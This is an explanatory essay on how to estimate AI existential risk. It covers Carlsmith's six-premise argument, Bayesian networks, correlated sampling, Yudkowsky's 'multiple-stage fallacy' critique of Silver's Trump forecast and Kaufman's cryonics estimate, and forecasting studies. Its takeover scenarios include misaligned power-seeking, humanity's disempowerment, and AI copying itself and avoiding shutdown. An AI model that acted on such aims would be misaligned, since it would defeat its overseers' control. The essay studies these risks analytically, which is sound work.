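The earlier example, in which a hypothesis H raised the probability of each of six premises from 0.3 to 0.9, is a small Bayesian network with one arrow from H to each premise. It needs 13 probabilities, one for H and two for each premise. If a second factor also has an arrow to every premise, the network needs 26, one for each factor and four for each premise. Without assumptions about which nodes depend on which, those eight yes-or-no nodes would need 255. The network needs fewer because the modeller leaves out some arrows, and each omission is a claim that two nodes don't depend on each other directly.

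A network also gives probabilities that can't be calculated from a list of six conditional probabilities. In the example with H, learning that the first premise is false lowers the probability of the sixth from 60 to 37.5 per cent. Carlsmith's six figures don't give the probability of disempowerment if alignment turns out to be easy, because each one is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

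*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with formalising these networks. Pearl also developed a method for using them to predict the effects of deliberate action, which requires the arrows to represent causes. Calculating a credence doesn't require this, so an arrow can run from "Yudkowsky is right" to each of the premises he predicted.

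Jackson and colleagues also describe two limits. The tables grow quickly, since each extra yes-or-no factor that points to a premise doubles the number of entries in that premise's table. And because the arrows cannot form a loop, a simple network cannot represent feedback, such as an accident that leads to regulation, which changes developers' incentives and therefore the chance of another accident. A modeller can represent this feedback by giving each year its own set of nodes, but the network then needs many more probabilities.

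### Sampling each premise from a range

People who are unsure what probability to give a premise sometimes write down a range instead. A computer can then draw a value for each premise from its range, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times. The result is a spread of possible products. This looks more careful than multiplying single numbers, but if the computer draws each value independently, it leaves the average where it was. For two premises with probabilities X and Y,

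mean of (X × Y) = mean of X × mean of Y + Cov(X, Y),

and independent draws make the covariance zero.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability for each of two premises is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent. If the two values are independent, the four equally likely products are 4, 16, 16 and 64 per cent. Their mean is 25 per cent, the same as 50 per cent times 50 per cent. If both values depend on a single theory, so that they are either both low or both high, the two equally likely products are 4 and 64 per cent, and their mean is 34 per cent.

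The forecaster could also get 34 per cent without sampling. If the first premise is true, the high value becomes four times as likely as the low one, so the second premise should have a conditional probability of 68 per cent. Multiplying that by the first premise's probability of 50 per cent gives 34 per cent. Independent sampling gives the wrong answer because it uses 50 per cent for the second premise whether or not the first is true.

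Carlsmith tried a rough model of this kind in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that accepts ranges. His low-end values gave a product of about 1 per cent, and his high-end values gave 40 per cent. Sampling narrowed this spread a little, but he noted that it missed some of the correlations. Omitting them would itself narrow the spread. If each of six premises has a one-in-ten chance of taking its high value, all six will be high in one sample in a million when the draws are independent, but in one in ten when a single theory sets all six.

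Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied sampling to Carlsmith's argument and emphasised that the typical result was much lower than the average. The example with independent draws has the same kind of gap, with a median of 16 per cent and a mean of 25 per cent. But someone who wants a single probability of catastrophe should use the mean, because that probability is an average over all the possible cases, including rare high-risk ones, weighted by how likely each is.

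In the same period, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project mapped the main hypotheses in the debate about AI risk and how the answer to one affects others, intending to attach probabilities later. Sampling can account for dependence between hypotheses only if someone has first mapped these connections.

### Risk models in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent models concern misuse of AI by people, where there is at least some data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does.

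Murray and colleagues estimated each attack's chance of success by dividing it into required steps, such as breaking into a network and then moving through it. The attack fails if any step fails, so it has the same structure as Carlsmith's argument. They used the chain rule, asking experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one and a particular score on a benchmark. The benchmark is a standard set of hacking tasks for AI systems. The score is a shared factor, since an AI system that can solve harder tasks is likely to help with several steps.

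They argued that experts need to consider only the previous step, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. This is correct if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. If it doesn't, considering only the previous step can lose information. In the example with two coins, the claim that exactly one landed heads has a probability of 1/2 given that the second landed heads, but zero given that both did.

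Murray and colleagues acknowledge that, because of their simplification, the network gives the overall probability of a successful attack but not the probability of success at any one step given success at any other. They also assume independence when an attacker can try several techniques and needs only one to work. If two techniques each have a 50 per cent chance, at least one works 75 per cent of the time when they are independent, but only 50 per cent when they always succeed or fail together. Positive dependence therefore lowers the probability that at least one technique works, although it raises the probability that every required step succeeds.

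Their sampling method preserves one important kind of correlation, because each run takes all its values from a single expert. An expert who thinks AI is very useful to attackers will probably give high figures throughout. Suppose one expert gives two steps 20 per cent each and another gives them 80 per cent each. Multiplying each expert's own figures and averaging the results gives a 34 per cent chance that both steps happen, while mixing the experts' answers at random would give 25 per cent.

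Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They attribute the practice partly to the work needed to estimate correlations, since the number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. These estimates may also be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

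The modellers respond by keeping models small where possible and building several with different structures. If the models give similar answers, the result probably isn't very sensitive to how each one represents dependence between the premises. If the answers differ, the modellers can see which assumption is responsible. Similar answers are weaker evidence if all the models leave out the same correlation.

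Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject what they call a "universal multiplication" of factors such as an AI system's capability, its autonomy and its access to the outside world. If a risk score is the product of these factors, it is zero whenever any one of them is zero, yet a system with no autonomy can still help a person do great harm. They therefore treat misaligned AI, human misuse, careless organisations and competitive pressure as separate routes, each with its own factors, that may affect one another.

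Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying features of AI systems as if every disaster needed all of them. They don't object to multiplying conditional probabilities, and they multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that it leads to a permanent loss, such as extinction. Carlsmith's particular scenario does need all of his premises, so the objection applies to his argument only if someone treats the product of their probabilities as the total risk from AI.

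They also point out that a safety measure can make a conditional probability look worse while reducing the overall risk. Suppose 10 in 100 futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in eight of them. A new safeguard prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the others. Humanity now recovers in two of the remaining three, so the chance of recovery after a catastrophe falls from 80 to 67 per cent, but the number of futures with a permanent loss falls from two to one. The same could happen with Carlsmith's premises. Better responses to warning shots would make Power-seeking less likely, but the failures that still occurred would tend to be the hardest to stop, so Disempowerment might become more likely given Power-seeking. A reader who lowers Carlsmith's figure for one premise may therefore also need to change the figure for the next.

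### What the models take from experts

All of these methods still require judgement about how the premises depend on one another. A network shows which conditional probabilities are needed, but somebody still has to supply them. Sienicki and Sienicki give no calibrated probabilities. Murray and colleagues used incident data for attacks without AI, but relied on expert judgement for the effect of AI on each step. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, and each had to give 50 estimates for the same type of attack. For the other eight types, the researchers used a language model instructed to answer as five different experts.

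On the one attack that both groups assessed, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes up to 70 per cent lower. The human answers had problems too. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a figure three times lower than it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

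Jackson and colleagues see a further problem with asking language models to estimate the danger from AI, because the models are the same kind of system being assessed. They would like to check individual parts of a risk model against experiments, such as trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Such a trial can test one step of a cyberattack, but no experiment can measure how likely humanity is to lose control after AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, so a forecaster has to imagine that the damage has happened and judge what would come next.

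## The multiple-stage fallacy and the election forecast behind it

Yudkowsky's main example of the multiple-stage fallacy is an election forecast. Most of its stages came true, so readers can compare the conditional probabilities it gave the later stages with what people believed after the earlier stages had happened.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, founder of the news site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. Arbital gives their names as Free-for-all, Heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, Winnowing, Delegate accumulation, and Endgame. The last two concern the delegates who choose the candidate and the party convention where they vote. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each stage. Multiplying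 six chances of 50 per cent gives 1.6 per cent, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2 per cent.

By the middle of March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. The two remaining factors of one half implied a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, but traders in prediction markets thought it much more likely. They buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 74 cents suggests a probability of about 74 per cent. *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries* (Rothschild, 2016) combined prices from several markets and put Trump's chance at 74 per cent on the morning of 15 March and 80 per cent that night, after five states had voted.

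Yudkowsky used the 74 per cent figure, which came from a good week for Trump. Athavaley's *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (2016) reported that his chance on PredictIt, a single market, fell from 67 per cent on 25 March to 44 per cent on 1 April. After he lost Wisconsin, the combined figure was 50 per cent, according to Good Authority's *Here's what prediction markets think about the Wisconsin results* (2016). The lowest of these prices is well above 25 per cent.

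Silver had moved away from his own list by then. In early January he gave Trump a 12 or 13 per cent chance, as Morris (2016) recounts in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. Iowa had not yet voted, so Trump had passed at most two stages, and a one-half chance at each of the other four would have given him only 6 per cent.

### Yudkowsky's three errors

Yudkowsky published his criticism on Facebook in March 2016. He defined the multiple-stage fallacy as listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying, and ending up with a small number. That describes a procedure, and he named three things that usually go wrong with it:

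1. People multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule find it hard to update far enough when they only imagine that the earlier stages have come true.
2. People overlook alternative routes, so they treat some stages as necessary when the outcome could happen without them.
3. People tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list can push the product for almost anything towards zero. A sceptic with a motive will be tempted to lengthen the list.

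Yudkowsky thought the first error was the main one in Silver's forecast. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, instead of asking how a Trump who had already survived the scrutiny and won early states would do.

The market prices suggest that alternative routes mattered in this case, although Yudkowsky doubted that they had mattered much. A candidate with a majority of the delegates wins on the convention's first ballot without a fight, and a candidate who lacks a majority can still win on a later ballot. Rothschild reported that on the night of 15 March traders gave Trump a 64 per cent chance of winning on the first ballot and another 16 per cent of winning at a contested convention. Silver's last two stages were therefore partly alternatives to each other. If Trump had a 50 per cent chance at each and needed only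 one of them, his chance would be 75 per cent, almost exactly the market price, so weak conditioning need not explain any of the gap between 25 and 74 per cent.

The same prices contradict Yudkowsky's illustration of the third error. He split the 74 per cent into roughly a 90 per cent chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80 per cent chance that he would then win the convention, and remarked how overconfident this would have sounded without a market to back it up. Even after Trump's victories that day, traders saw a 36 per cent chance of a second ballot, so they did not think Trump was 90 per cent likely to have a majority. Yudkowsky's general point still holds for stages that are all necessary, since two factors with a product of 74 per cent must average about 86 per cent.

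### The conjunction fallacy and the older name

Yudkowsky used to call the multiple-stage fallacy the "conjunction fallacy fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) describes it as a reliable part of human judgement. In the best-known experiment, people read about a woman called Linda, who sounds like a political activist, and many judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

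People who have learned about the conjunction fallacy know that every added condition makes a story less probable. Yudkowsky complained that people use this lesson to argue against outcomes they doubt. They describe the outcome as a long series of conditions, then warn about the fallacy if anyone still finds the outcome plausible. The same method can make events that have already happened look absurdly unlikely.

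He changed the name after a reader pointed out a problem with it. The phrase had also been the subject line of a 2006 mailing-list argument in which Yudkowsky defended the standard interpretation of the Linda experiment against Richard Loosemore, who thought people might be reading the question differently than the experimenters intended.

### A low forecast with high later probabilities

Silver's starting figure of 2 per cent could have been about right even if his later conditional probabilities were badly wrong. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 5 per cent chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, and a 95 per cent chance that he was a weak one, with a 40 per cent chance. Suppose also that the stages are independent once we know which he is. His chance of the nomination was then

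0.05 × 0.9⁶ + 0.95 × 0.4⁶ = 3.0 per cent.

The hypothesis that Trump is strong corresponds to H in the six-premise example, and each stage he passes multiplies its odds by 2.25.

| Stages passed | Probability that he is strong | Chance of passing the next stage | Chance of the nomination | Chance if every stage is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 43% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| One | 11% | 45% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
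| Two | 21% | 51% | 15.8% | 6.3% |
| Three | 37% | 59% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| Four | 57% | 69% | 53.3% | 25.0% |
| Five | 75% | 78% | 77.6% | 50.0% |

The two forecasts begin less than two percentage points apart. After four stages, the model gives 53 per cent and Silver's forecast gives 25. In this model, Silver's 50 per cent per stage is a little too high for the first two stages and much too low for the last two, and these errors partly cancel when the stages are multiplied. A reader who saw only the final figures in August would have had little reason to prefer either forecast.

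The invented numbers show only that this could happen, and they leave out a causal link between the stages. Surviving the early stages revealed Trump's strength, but it also helped him in the later ones. By January, according to *Did data journalism lose*, a post on a forecasting site run from Princeton, he had lasted long enough for the Republican nomination rules to tilt in his favour.

The market price in March is also not quite the number Silver should have written down in August. By March, traders knew Trump's margins of victory in the first four stages and who was left in the race. Rothschild noted that John Kasich's win in Ohio kept him in the race, which kept the anti-Trump vote divided. In August, a forecaster had to average over all the ways Trump might get through those stages, including narrow wins against a single strong opponent. The right conditional probability could have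 been well below 74 per cent and still well above 25.

### What Silver thought he had got wrong

Silver published his own account in May 2016, writing "We didn't just get unlucky" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*). He called the early forecasts overconfident and thought most of the problem may have been that they came from educated guesses rather than a statistical model. Past contests suggested that Trump was an underdog, but there were too few of them to justify such a low figure. Morris explains that the modern nomination process dates only from 1972.

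Silver also thought a more reasonable starting figure would have been 10 to 12 per cent. A reader's comment under Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, explains this range. Silver had counted six to eight earlier candidates whom he considered similar to Trump, all of whom lost. If a forecaster first treats every possible success rate as equally likely and then sees n failures and no successes, the probability of success next time is 1/(n + 2). That gives 12.5 per cent after six failures and 10 per cent after eight. Sam Wang, who had relied on polls and taken Trump seriously by January, was unimpressed. He thought the new figure was high enough to spare embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and he doubted Silver would have revised his estimate if Trump had lost.

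None of the lessons that Business Insider lists from Silver's account concerns dependence between the stages, and Yudkowsky's diagnosis can't explain all of the error that Silver admitted. Suppose Silver had foreseen the market price exactly and given Trump a 74 per cent chance of the nomination after passing four stages. With the first four factors still at one half, his August forecast would have been 0.5⁴ × 0.74, or 4.6 per cent. To reach 10 to 12 per cent, he would also have had to give Trump about a 61 to 63 per cent chance at each of the first four stages. Any fault in his one-half estimates for those stages lies partly in how he judged Trump at the outset, before there was anything to condition on.

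### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky was harshest about a different estimate, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), the blogger Jeff Kaufman considered whether to sign up for cryonics, which means having one's body frozen after death in the hope that future technology can revive it. It would cost him about $300 a year, and he decided he would pay if the chance of success was at least 1 in 33. He then listed 31 things that could go wrong. *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, has his original numbers.

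| Part of the process | Risks listed | Chance that something goes wrong | Running chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting frozen | 13 | 86% | 13.7% |
| Staying frozen | 7 | 80% | 2.7% |
| Being revived | 10 | 93% | 0.19% |
| Anything else | 1 | 5% | 0.18% |

The result was 1 in 567. Yudkowsky wrote that the page committed the first two errors at great length and invited the third as much as possible.

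Yudkowsky was wrong to accuse Kaufman of multiplying unconditional probabilities. Kaufman had explained in a footnote that each probability was conditional on nothing earlier on the list having gone wrong. For example, he estimated the probability that his cryonics company would go out of business given that society had not collapsed first. Kaufman pointed this out in his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and suggested that Yudkowsky might have missed the footnote.

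It is harder to say whether Kaufman had updated far enough. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman gave only about a 3 per cent chance to being frozen and kept frozen successfully, so anyone who learned that it had happened should be very surprised and look for an explanation. If cryonics had become popular and rich, for example, somebody would be much more likely to develop the technology for revival, and nine of the ten risks at that stage would shrink. Kaufman agreed that such updates are hard to make, and saw this as a reason to take predictions of this kind less seriously. He had made some of them, though. He gave only a 5 per cent risk that running a revived mind on a computer would be too expensive, because he expected a society able to get that far to have cheap, powerful computers.

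On Kaufman's original figures, the overall chance would be only 1 in 38 even if revival were certain for everyone who stayed frozen. That is below his threshold of 1 in 33 for signing up, so a better update about revival alone could not have changed his decision. One LessWrong reader also disputed his figures for freezing and storage, arguing that cryonics companies botch a fair number of cases but nowhere near 86 per cent. Kaufman answered that much of the 86 per cent came from risks that would not show up in any company's records, such as the risk that freezing destroys information the brain needs.

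Kaufman said he had looked for alternative routes and found none that mattered. His list assumed that people would be revived as computer simulations. He had considered physical revival but gave it less than a 0.1 per cent chance because the chemicals that protect the frozen tissue are toxic.

The complaint about middling probabilities is stronger. Kaufman put 17 of his 31 risks at 10 per cent or less, but he also added an entry for "other" problems to each part of the process. Together, these entries gave a 74 per cent chance of failure for reasons he couldn't name. Removing them raises the chance of success almost fourfold, to 1 in 147. He admitted that this was a problem in the first version and said he had corrected it in the next.

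That next version is better evidence about the method than the argument over the first. About a year later, in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman gave five other people a list of 24 risks, asked them to assume success at all the earlier steps when estimating each one, and multiplied everyone's answers in the same way. The most optimistic of the six, counting Kaufman, got a 65 per cent chance of success, while Kaufman got 1 in 1,500. A long list of risks therefore does not always produce a tiny probability of success. Much of Kaufman's pessimism came from a single question, whether current freezing methods preserve everything that matters. After reading a neuroscientist's comments, he put the chance that they don't at 95 per cent, while another participant put it at 35. Had Kaufman used 35 per cent, his result would have been about 1 in 115.

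This version did not persuade Yudkowsky either. According to Kaufman, he called it a trick of "unpacking", arguing that people give a category more total probability when someone divides it into smaller pieces. He could make cryonics sound almost certain to work by lumping the failures together and listing many routes to success. Another commenter replied that dividing up a plan also corrects a common tendency to underestimate how many things can go wrong, and that the fairest approach is to divide up both sides.

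### Whether "fallacy" is the right word

Six tosses of a fair coin have a 1.6 per cent chance of all landing heads, the same figure that Silver's list gives, and this calculation is correct. The chain rule holds for any number of stages, so the three errors must lie in the probabilities people choose and the stages they treat as necessary. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the error is in using multiple stages.

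Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post made this objection. One asked whether the fallacy meant dividing an event into stages or making the mistakes that Yudkowsky listed. With Silver, Yudkowsky had at least tried to identify particular mistakes, but with Kaufman he seemed to treat the presence of many stages as enough. Others thought the word "fallacy" encouraged this, because once a kind of reasoning has a reputation as a fallacy, a critic can point to an example and feel no need to show what is wrong with it.

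Yudkowsky meant to warn people against the method as well as the mistakes. He wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to, and Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology" on the grounds that even Silver couldn't use it successfully. This is an empirical claim that people make the errors so often, and find them so hard to avoid even after a warning, that they would do better without the method. *Multiple stages of fallacy*, a 2023 LessWrong post, makes a similar claim about estimates of AI takeover. If this claim is true, "fallacy" is a fair name for the habit of reasoning this way, even though every step in the arithmetic is valid.

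Yudkowsky offered two examples, which is very little evidence for a claim about how people usually reason. He chose both because he thought they were bad, and nobody knows yet whether cryonics will work. One commenter saw no evidence that the error was common and worried more about overconfidence based on crude models. Another replied that a tiny product is itself an overconfident answer. Both can be right about the same forecast. Silver gave each stage a 50 per cent chance, which expressed no confidence either way, but multiplying the stages together implied a more than 98 per cent chance that Trump would lose.

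The evidence in favour of the method is thin too. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting research programme, recalled that its top forecasters used this technique "all the time" and that nobody thought it inaccurate. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists fifteen practices associated with success, ordered roughly by importance and confidence. "Fermi-izing", or breaking a question into parts that are easier to estimate, is thirteenth, and it covers much more than multiplying the probabilities of stages.

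Kaufman's evidence came from business. Companies often estimate the share of website visitors who will buy something by estimating the share who pass each step, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the final figure. But a company can measure each conditional probability, for example by counting how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay, so nobody has to imagine being surprised by an earlier step. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can't do this, and neither could Silver, who was judging a single contest with few precedents. Kaufman rightly asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, since only a collection of forecasts with known outcomes could show how often people make these errors.

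Calling an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy gives a reader three errors to check for, but it is no reason to change the number until someone has shown that nearly everyone makes these errors. Carlsmith had partly dealt with two of them by using conditional probabilities and making a small allowance for other routes, though a critic might call that allowance too small. We also cannot tell from the label whether his 40 per cent for Disempowerment is low because he had good reasons, because he shied away from a higher figure, or because he never fully imagined a world in which the first four premises had come true.

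## Updating too little on premises imagined true

Using conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did, doesn't guarantee that a forecaster updates enough. A forecaster judging how likely Disempowerment would be after a trillion dollars of damage may start from their current estimate of how dangerous AI is, raise it somewhat to account for the damage, and still give a lower probability than they would if the damage had really happened.

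### What a partial update costs

The earlier example with six premises and a shared factor, H, illustrates how much updating too little can lower the estimate. Each premise has an unconditional probability of 0.6, but the correct conditional probabilities rise from 0.60 to 0.90 and multiply to 26.6 per cent. A forecaster who starts from 0.6 every time and moves only halfway to the correct figure gets 0.60, 0.68, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 and 0.75, which multiply to 12.0 per cent.

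None of these numbers is more than 15 percentage points too low, and a reader might think 0.75 is reasonable for the last premise. But the product is less than half of what it should be, because the five errors, though modest, are all underestimates.

| Share of the correct change that the forecaster makes | Probability given to the sixth premise | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 4.7% |
| A quarter | 0.67 | 7.7% |
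| Half | 0.75 | 12.0% |
| Three quarters | 0.82 | 18.2% |
| All | 0.90 | 26.6% |
| A quarter too much | 0.97 | 37.9% |

The loss is smaller if the forecaster keeps track of H. Suppose they underrate what each true premise reveals about H, so that two true premises raise its odds only as much as one should. The evidence still accumulates, and after five true premises they are 94 per cent sure of H instead of 99.6. They get a product of 17.8 per cent. The forecaster who gets 12.0 per cent starts again from 0.6 at every premise, so the shortfall never shrinks.

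### Rules of thumb behind several premises

People may update too little because they often judge separate premises by the same few rules of thumb. Someone who thinks technology changes gradually will doubt that alignment is hard, because weaker systems should reveal the problems first. The same person will doubt that AI could disempower humanity, because no system should get far enough ahead. Someone who thinks society copes badly with strong commercial incentives will expect companies to build APS systems and to deploy them carelessly.

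For this to make a forecaster's product too low, three things have to be true:

1. One rule of thumb lies behind the forecaster's doubts about several premises.
2. The truth of an earlier premise would be evidence against that rule.
3. When the forecaster supposes that the earlier premise is true, they change the facts but keep the rule.

Carlsmith expected testing to expose many misaligned systems, early accidents to make people cautious, and a disaster to provoke a strong response. A general belief that people notice and correct their mistakes supports all three expectations, so it plausibly lowers his estimates for Alignment difficulty, Power-seeking and Disempowerment.

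Whether the second is true depends on the premise. Alignment could be hard for technical reasons even if people are good at correcting mistakes, so learning that it is hard need not count much against the belief that they are. A trillion dollars of damage counts against that belief more, because by then people have failed to stop a system in time. In the earlier example, such damage raised the probability of weak institutions from 50 to 80 per cent.

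The third claim is about psychology, and the argument for it is mostly introspective. A forecaster who is asked about Disempowerment makes another prediction about the world, and nothing prompts them to reconsider the rule that produced their earlier predictions. Carlsmith's figures do imply that strong incentives raise the probability of Alignment difficulty from 15 to 40 per cent, but that is a causal effect, which is easier to imagine. He may have adjusted too little for the evidential effect of the earlier premises being true. After Soares's comments, he was thinking of raising his figure for at least one premise, Disempowerment.

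### Credit for a rival's predictions

Another explanation is that forecasters may not understand the opposing view well enough. People usually make estimates like Carlsmith's because others have predicted a catastrophe. If stages that a forecaster thought unlikely keep happening, and those others expected them, the forecaster should trust their view of the world more. But the forecaster may not be able to work out what that view implies for the next stage, even if they defer to its conclusions.

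Stock trading provides an analogy. Suppose a trader bets against the market price of Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses money each time. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the price of Boeing, even if the reasons for the four bets are unrelated. The losses are evidence that the market values shares better than the trader does, even though the trader hasn't learned from them how to value Boeing.

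The trader and the market disagreed on all three days, but the two sides of the AI dispute agree about many of the premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave quick figures for all six of Carlsmith's premises, and their product is about 69 per cent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent credence that Soares's figures are right and an 80 per cent credence that Carlsmith's are. The reader can use Bayes' theorem to update the credence in Soares's figures as the premises come true.

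| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Credence in Soares's figures once this premise is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 85% | 25% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 29% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 48% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 95% | 57% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 76% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 77% |

Assuming the first two premises are true raises the credence in Soares's figures only from 20 to 29 per cent, because Carlsmith also expected them to be true. Assuming that alignment is difficult raises it much more, because Soares thought this more than twice as likely as Carlsmith did.

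This reader's probability that all six premises are true is 17.9 per cent. If the reader kept the 20 per cent credence in the rival view fixed and averaged the two sets of figures premise by premise, the product would be 10.1 per cent. For Disempowerment, the correct conditional probability is 72 per cent, while the fixed average is 51 per cent. Failing to raise credence in a rival view as the premises are imagined true can therefore lower the result nearly as much as updating only halfway, even for a reader who takes the rival seriously from the start. Carlsmith may already have allowed for some of this in his report, since Soares and his colleagues had criticised a draft.

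### Who deserves the credit for a list

Soares went further, saying that early successes should raise trust in the rest of a list. A forecaster who isn't sure their picture of the world is right will keep the probabilities of later stages away from 0 and 1. Once the first stages have come true, Soares argued, the forecaster should worry less about being wrong and can give the later stages more extreme probabilities.

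How much the early stages of a list support the rest depends on who wrote the list and what else they predicted. Carlsmith, who wrote this one, thought its first two stages more likely than not but gave the whole list a probability of about 5 per cent. Someone who expects AI to turn out well could write a list with the same beginning, in which APS systems become possible, companies have strong incentives to build them, and engineers then learn to control them. If Possibility and Incentives are true, they support both lists equally. The lists first differ at Alignment difficulty, so whether that stage turns out true would be the first good evidence for one over the other.

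Carlsmith gives an example in which early steps do support later ones. A chief executive presents a detailed plan with many steps for making a company succeed. The executive can push for each step and may have chosen the steps because they are achievable. A person who forecasts an AI catastrophe has much less control over the later steps, so early success counts mainly as evidence of good judgement.

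Soares offered his own numbers as an example of updating too little. He estimated 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent with six, and he took the lower figure as a sign that he had not fully allowed for the links between stages. But he chose the six probabilities off the cuff, to the nearest five points. The whole difference comes from two places where the six-premise version is about five points lower. He gave alignment difficulty 90 per cent there instead of 95, and the final stages a combined probability of about 90 per cent instead of 95. Rounding may therefore explain much of the difference.

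### A mathematical result about deference

Logical induction offers a more formal argument for deferring to a source that has been right. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Its probabilities are good enough that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount.

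Suppose a fairly simple program prints an endless series of statements that are consistent with the axioms. As the series goes on, the probability that a logical inductor gives to the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 1. This happens however unlikely the statements seemed separately, and even if none of them follows logically from the others. The inductor learns to rely on the program without any insight into why the program is right.

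Ordinary probability gives a simpler version of the same result. Let c be the probability that every statement on an endless list is true. By the chain rule, if each statement's probability is taken conditional on all the earlier ones being true, the product of these probabilities is at least c, however far down the list one goes. If c is greater than zero, only finitely many of them can be 50 per cent or lower, and the same is true of any other threshold below 100 per cent.

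That limited number can cover a list as short as Carlsmith's, which has six premises. Suppose a reasoner gives an endless list a probability, c, of 1 per cent. The reasoner can then give each of the first six statements a conditional probability of 50 per cent without breaking any rule, because six halves multiply to 1.6 per cent. A seventh would bring the product down to 0.8 per cent, which is below c. Under the theorem, the reasoner must eventually come to trust a reliable source, but this need not happen within the first six statements.

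A short list is also compatible with more than one source. Two programs may print the same first four statements and then contradict each other. Their records are equally good after four statements, so how much to trust each program still depends on how plausible it was at the start.

### Updating too far

A forecaster can also update too much, by giving a rival credit for predicting something that everyone expected or by overlooking how people would respond to an early disaster. They may also imagine an unusually alarming version of an event. For example, the premise that an AI system resisted being shut down would be true if the system fought off a government, but also if it ignored one command in a laboratory.

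The probability of a catastrophe given some event cannot exceed the overall probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of the event. Someone who gives 0.1 per cent to catastrophe and 5 per cent to the event can therefore give catastrophe at most a 2 per cent probability if the event happens. This limit rules out the worst cases of updating too much, but there is no equally simple check for updating too little. A conditional probability equal to the unconditional one is always consistent, and would be right if the catastrophe and the event were independent.

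### How forecasters expect to update

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how future events would change their estimates of AI risk. The first, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters, meaning people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The other eleven were AI specialists and researchers concerned about the risk. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent.

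The participants considered dozens of events that might happen, most of them by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on a few. Two events appeared in both the quick questions and the slow ones.

| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Median sceptic's risk if it happens | Median concerned participant's risk if it happens |
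|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Ten minutes | 0.25% | 20% |
| The same | An hour | 1.0% | 25% |
| Two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people | Ten minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same | An hour | 1.3% | 17% |

On both events, the sceptics' answers were about four times higher when they had longer to think, as one would expect if people who imagine a surprising event quickly don't work through all its implications. But the quick and slow versions were worded slightly differently for the first event and may have been for the second, so time may not be the only cause. More thought also doesn't always mean a larger update. The concerned group's median for the deadly incidents was well above the starting 25 per cent in the quick version and well below it in the slow one.

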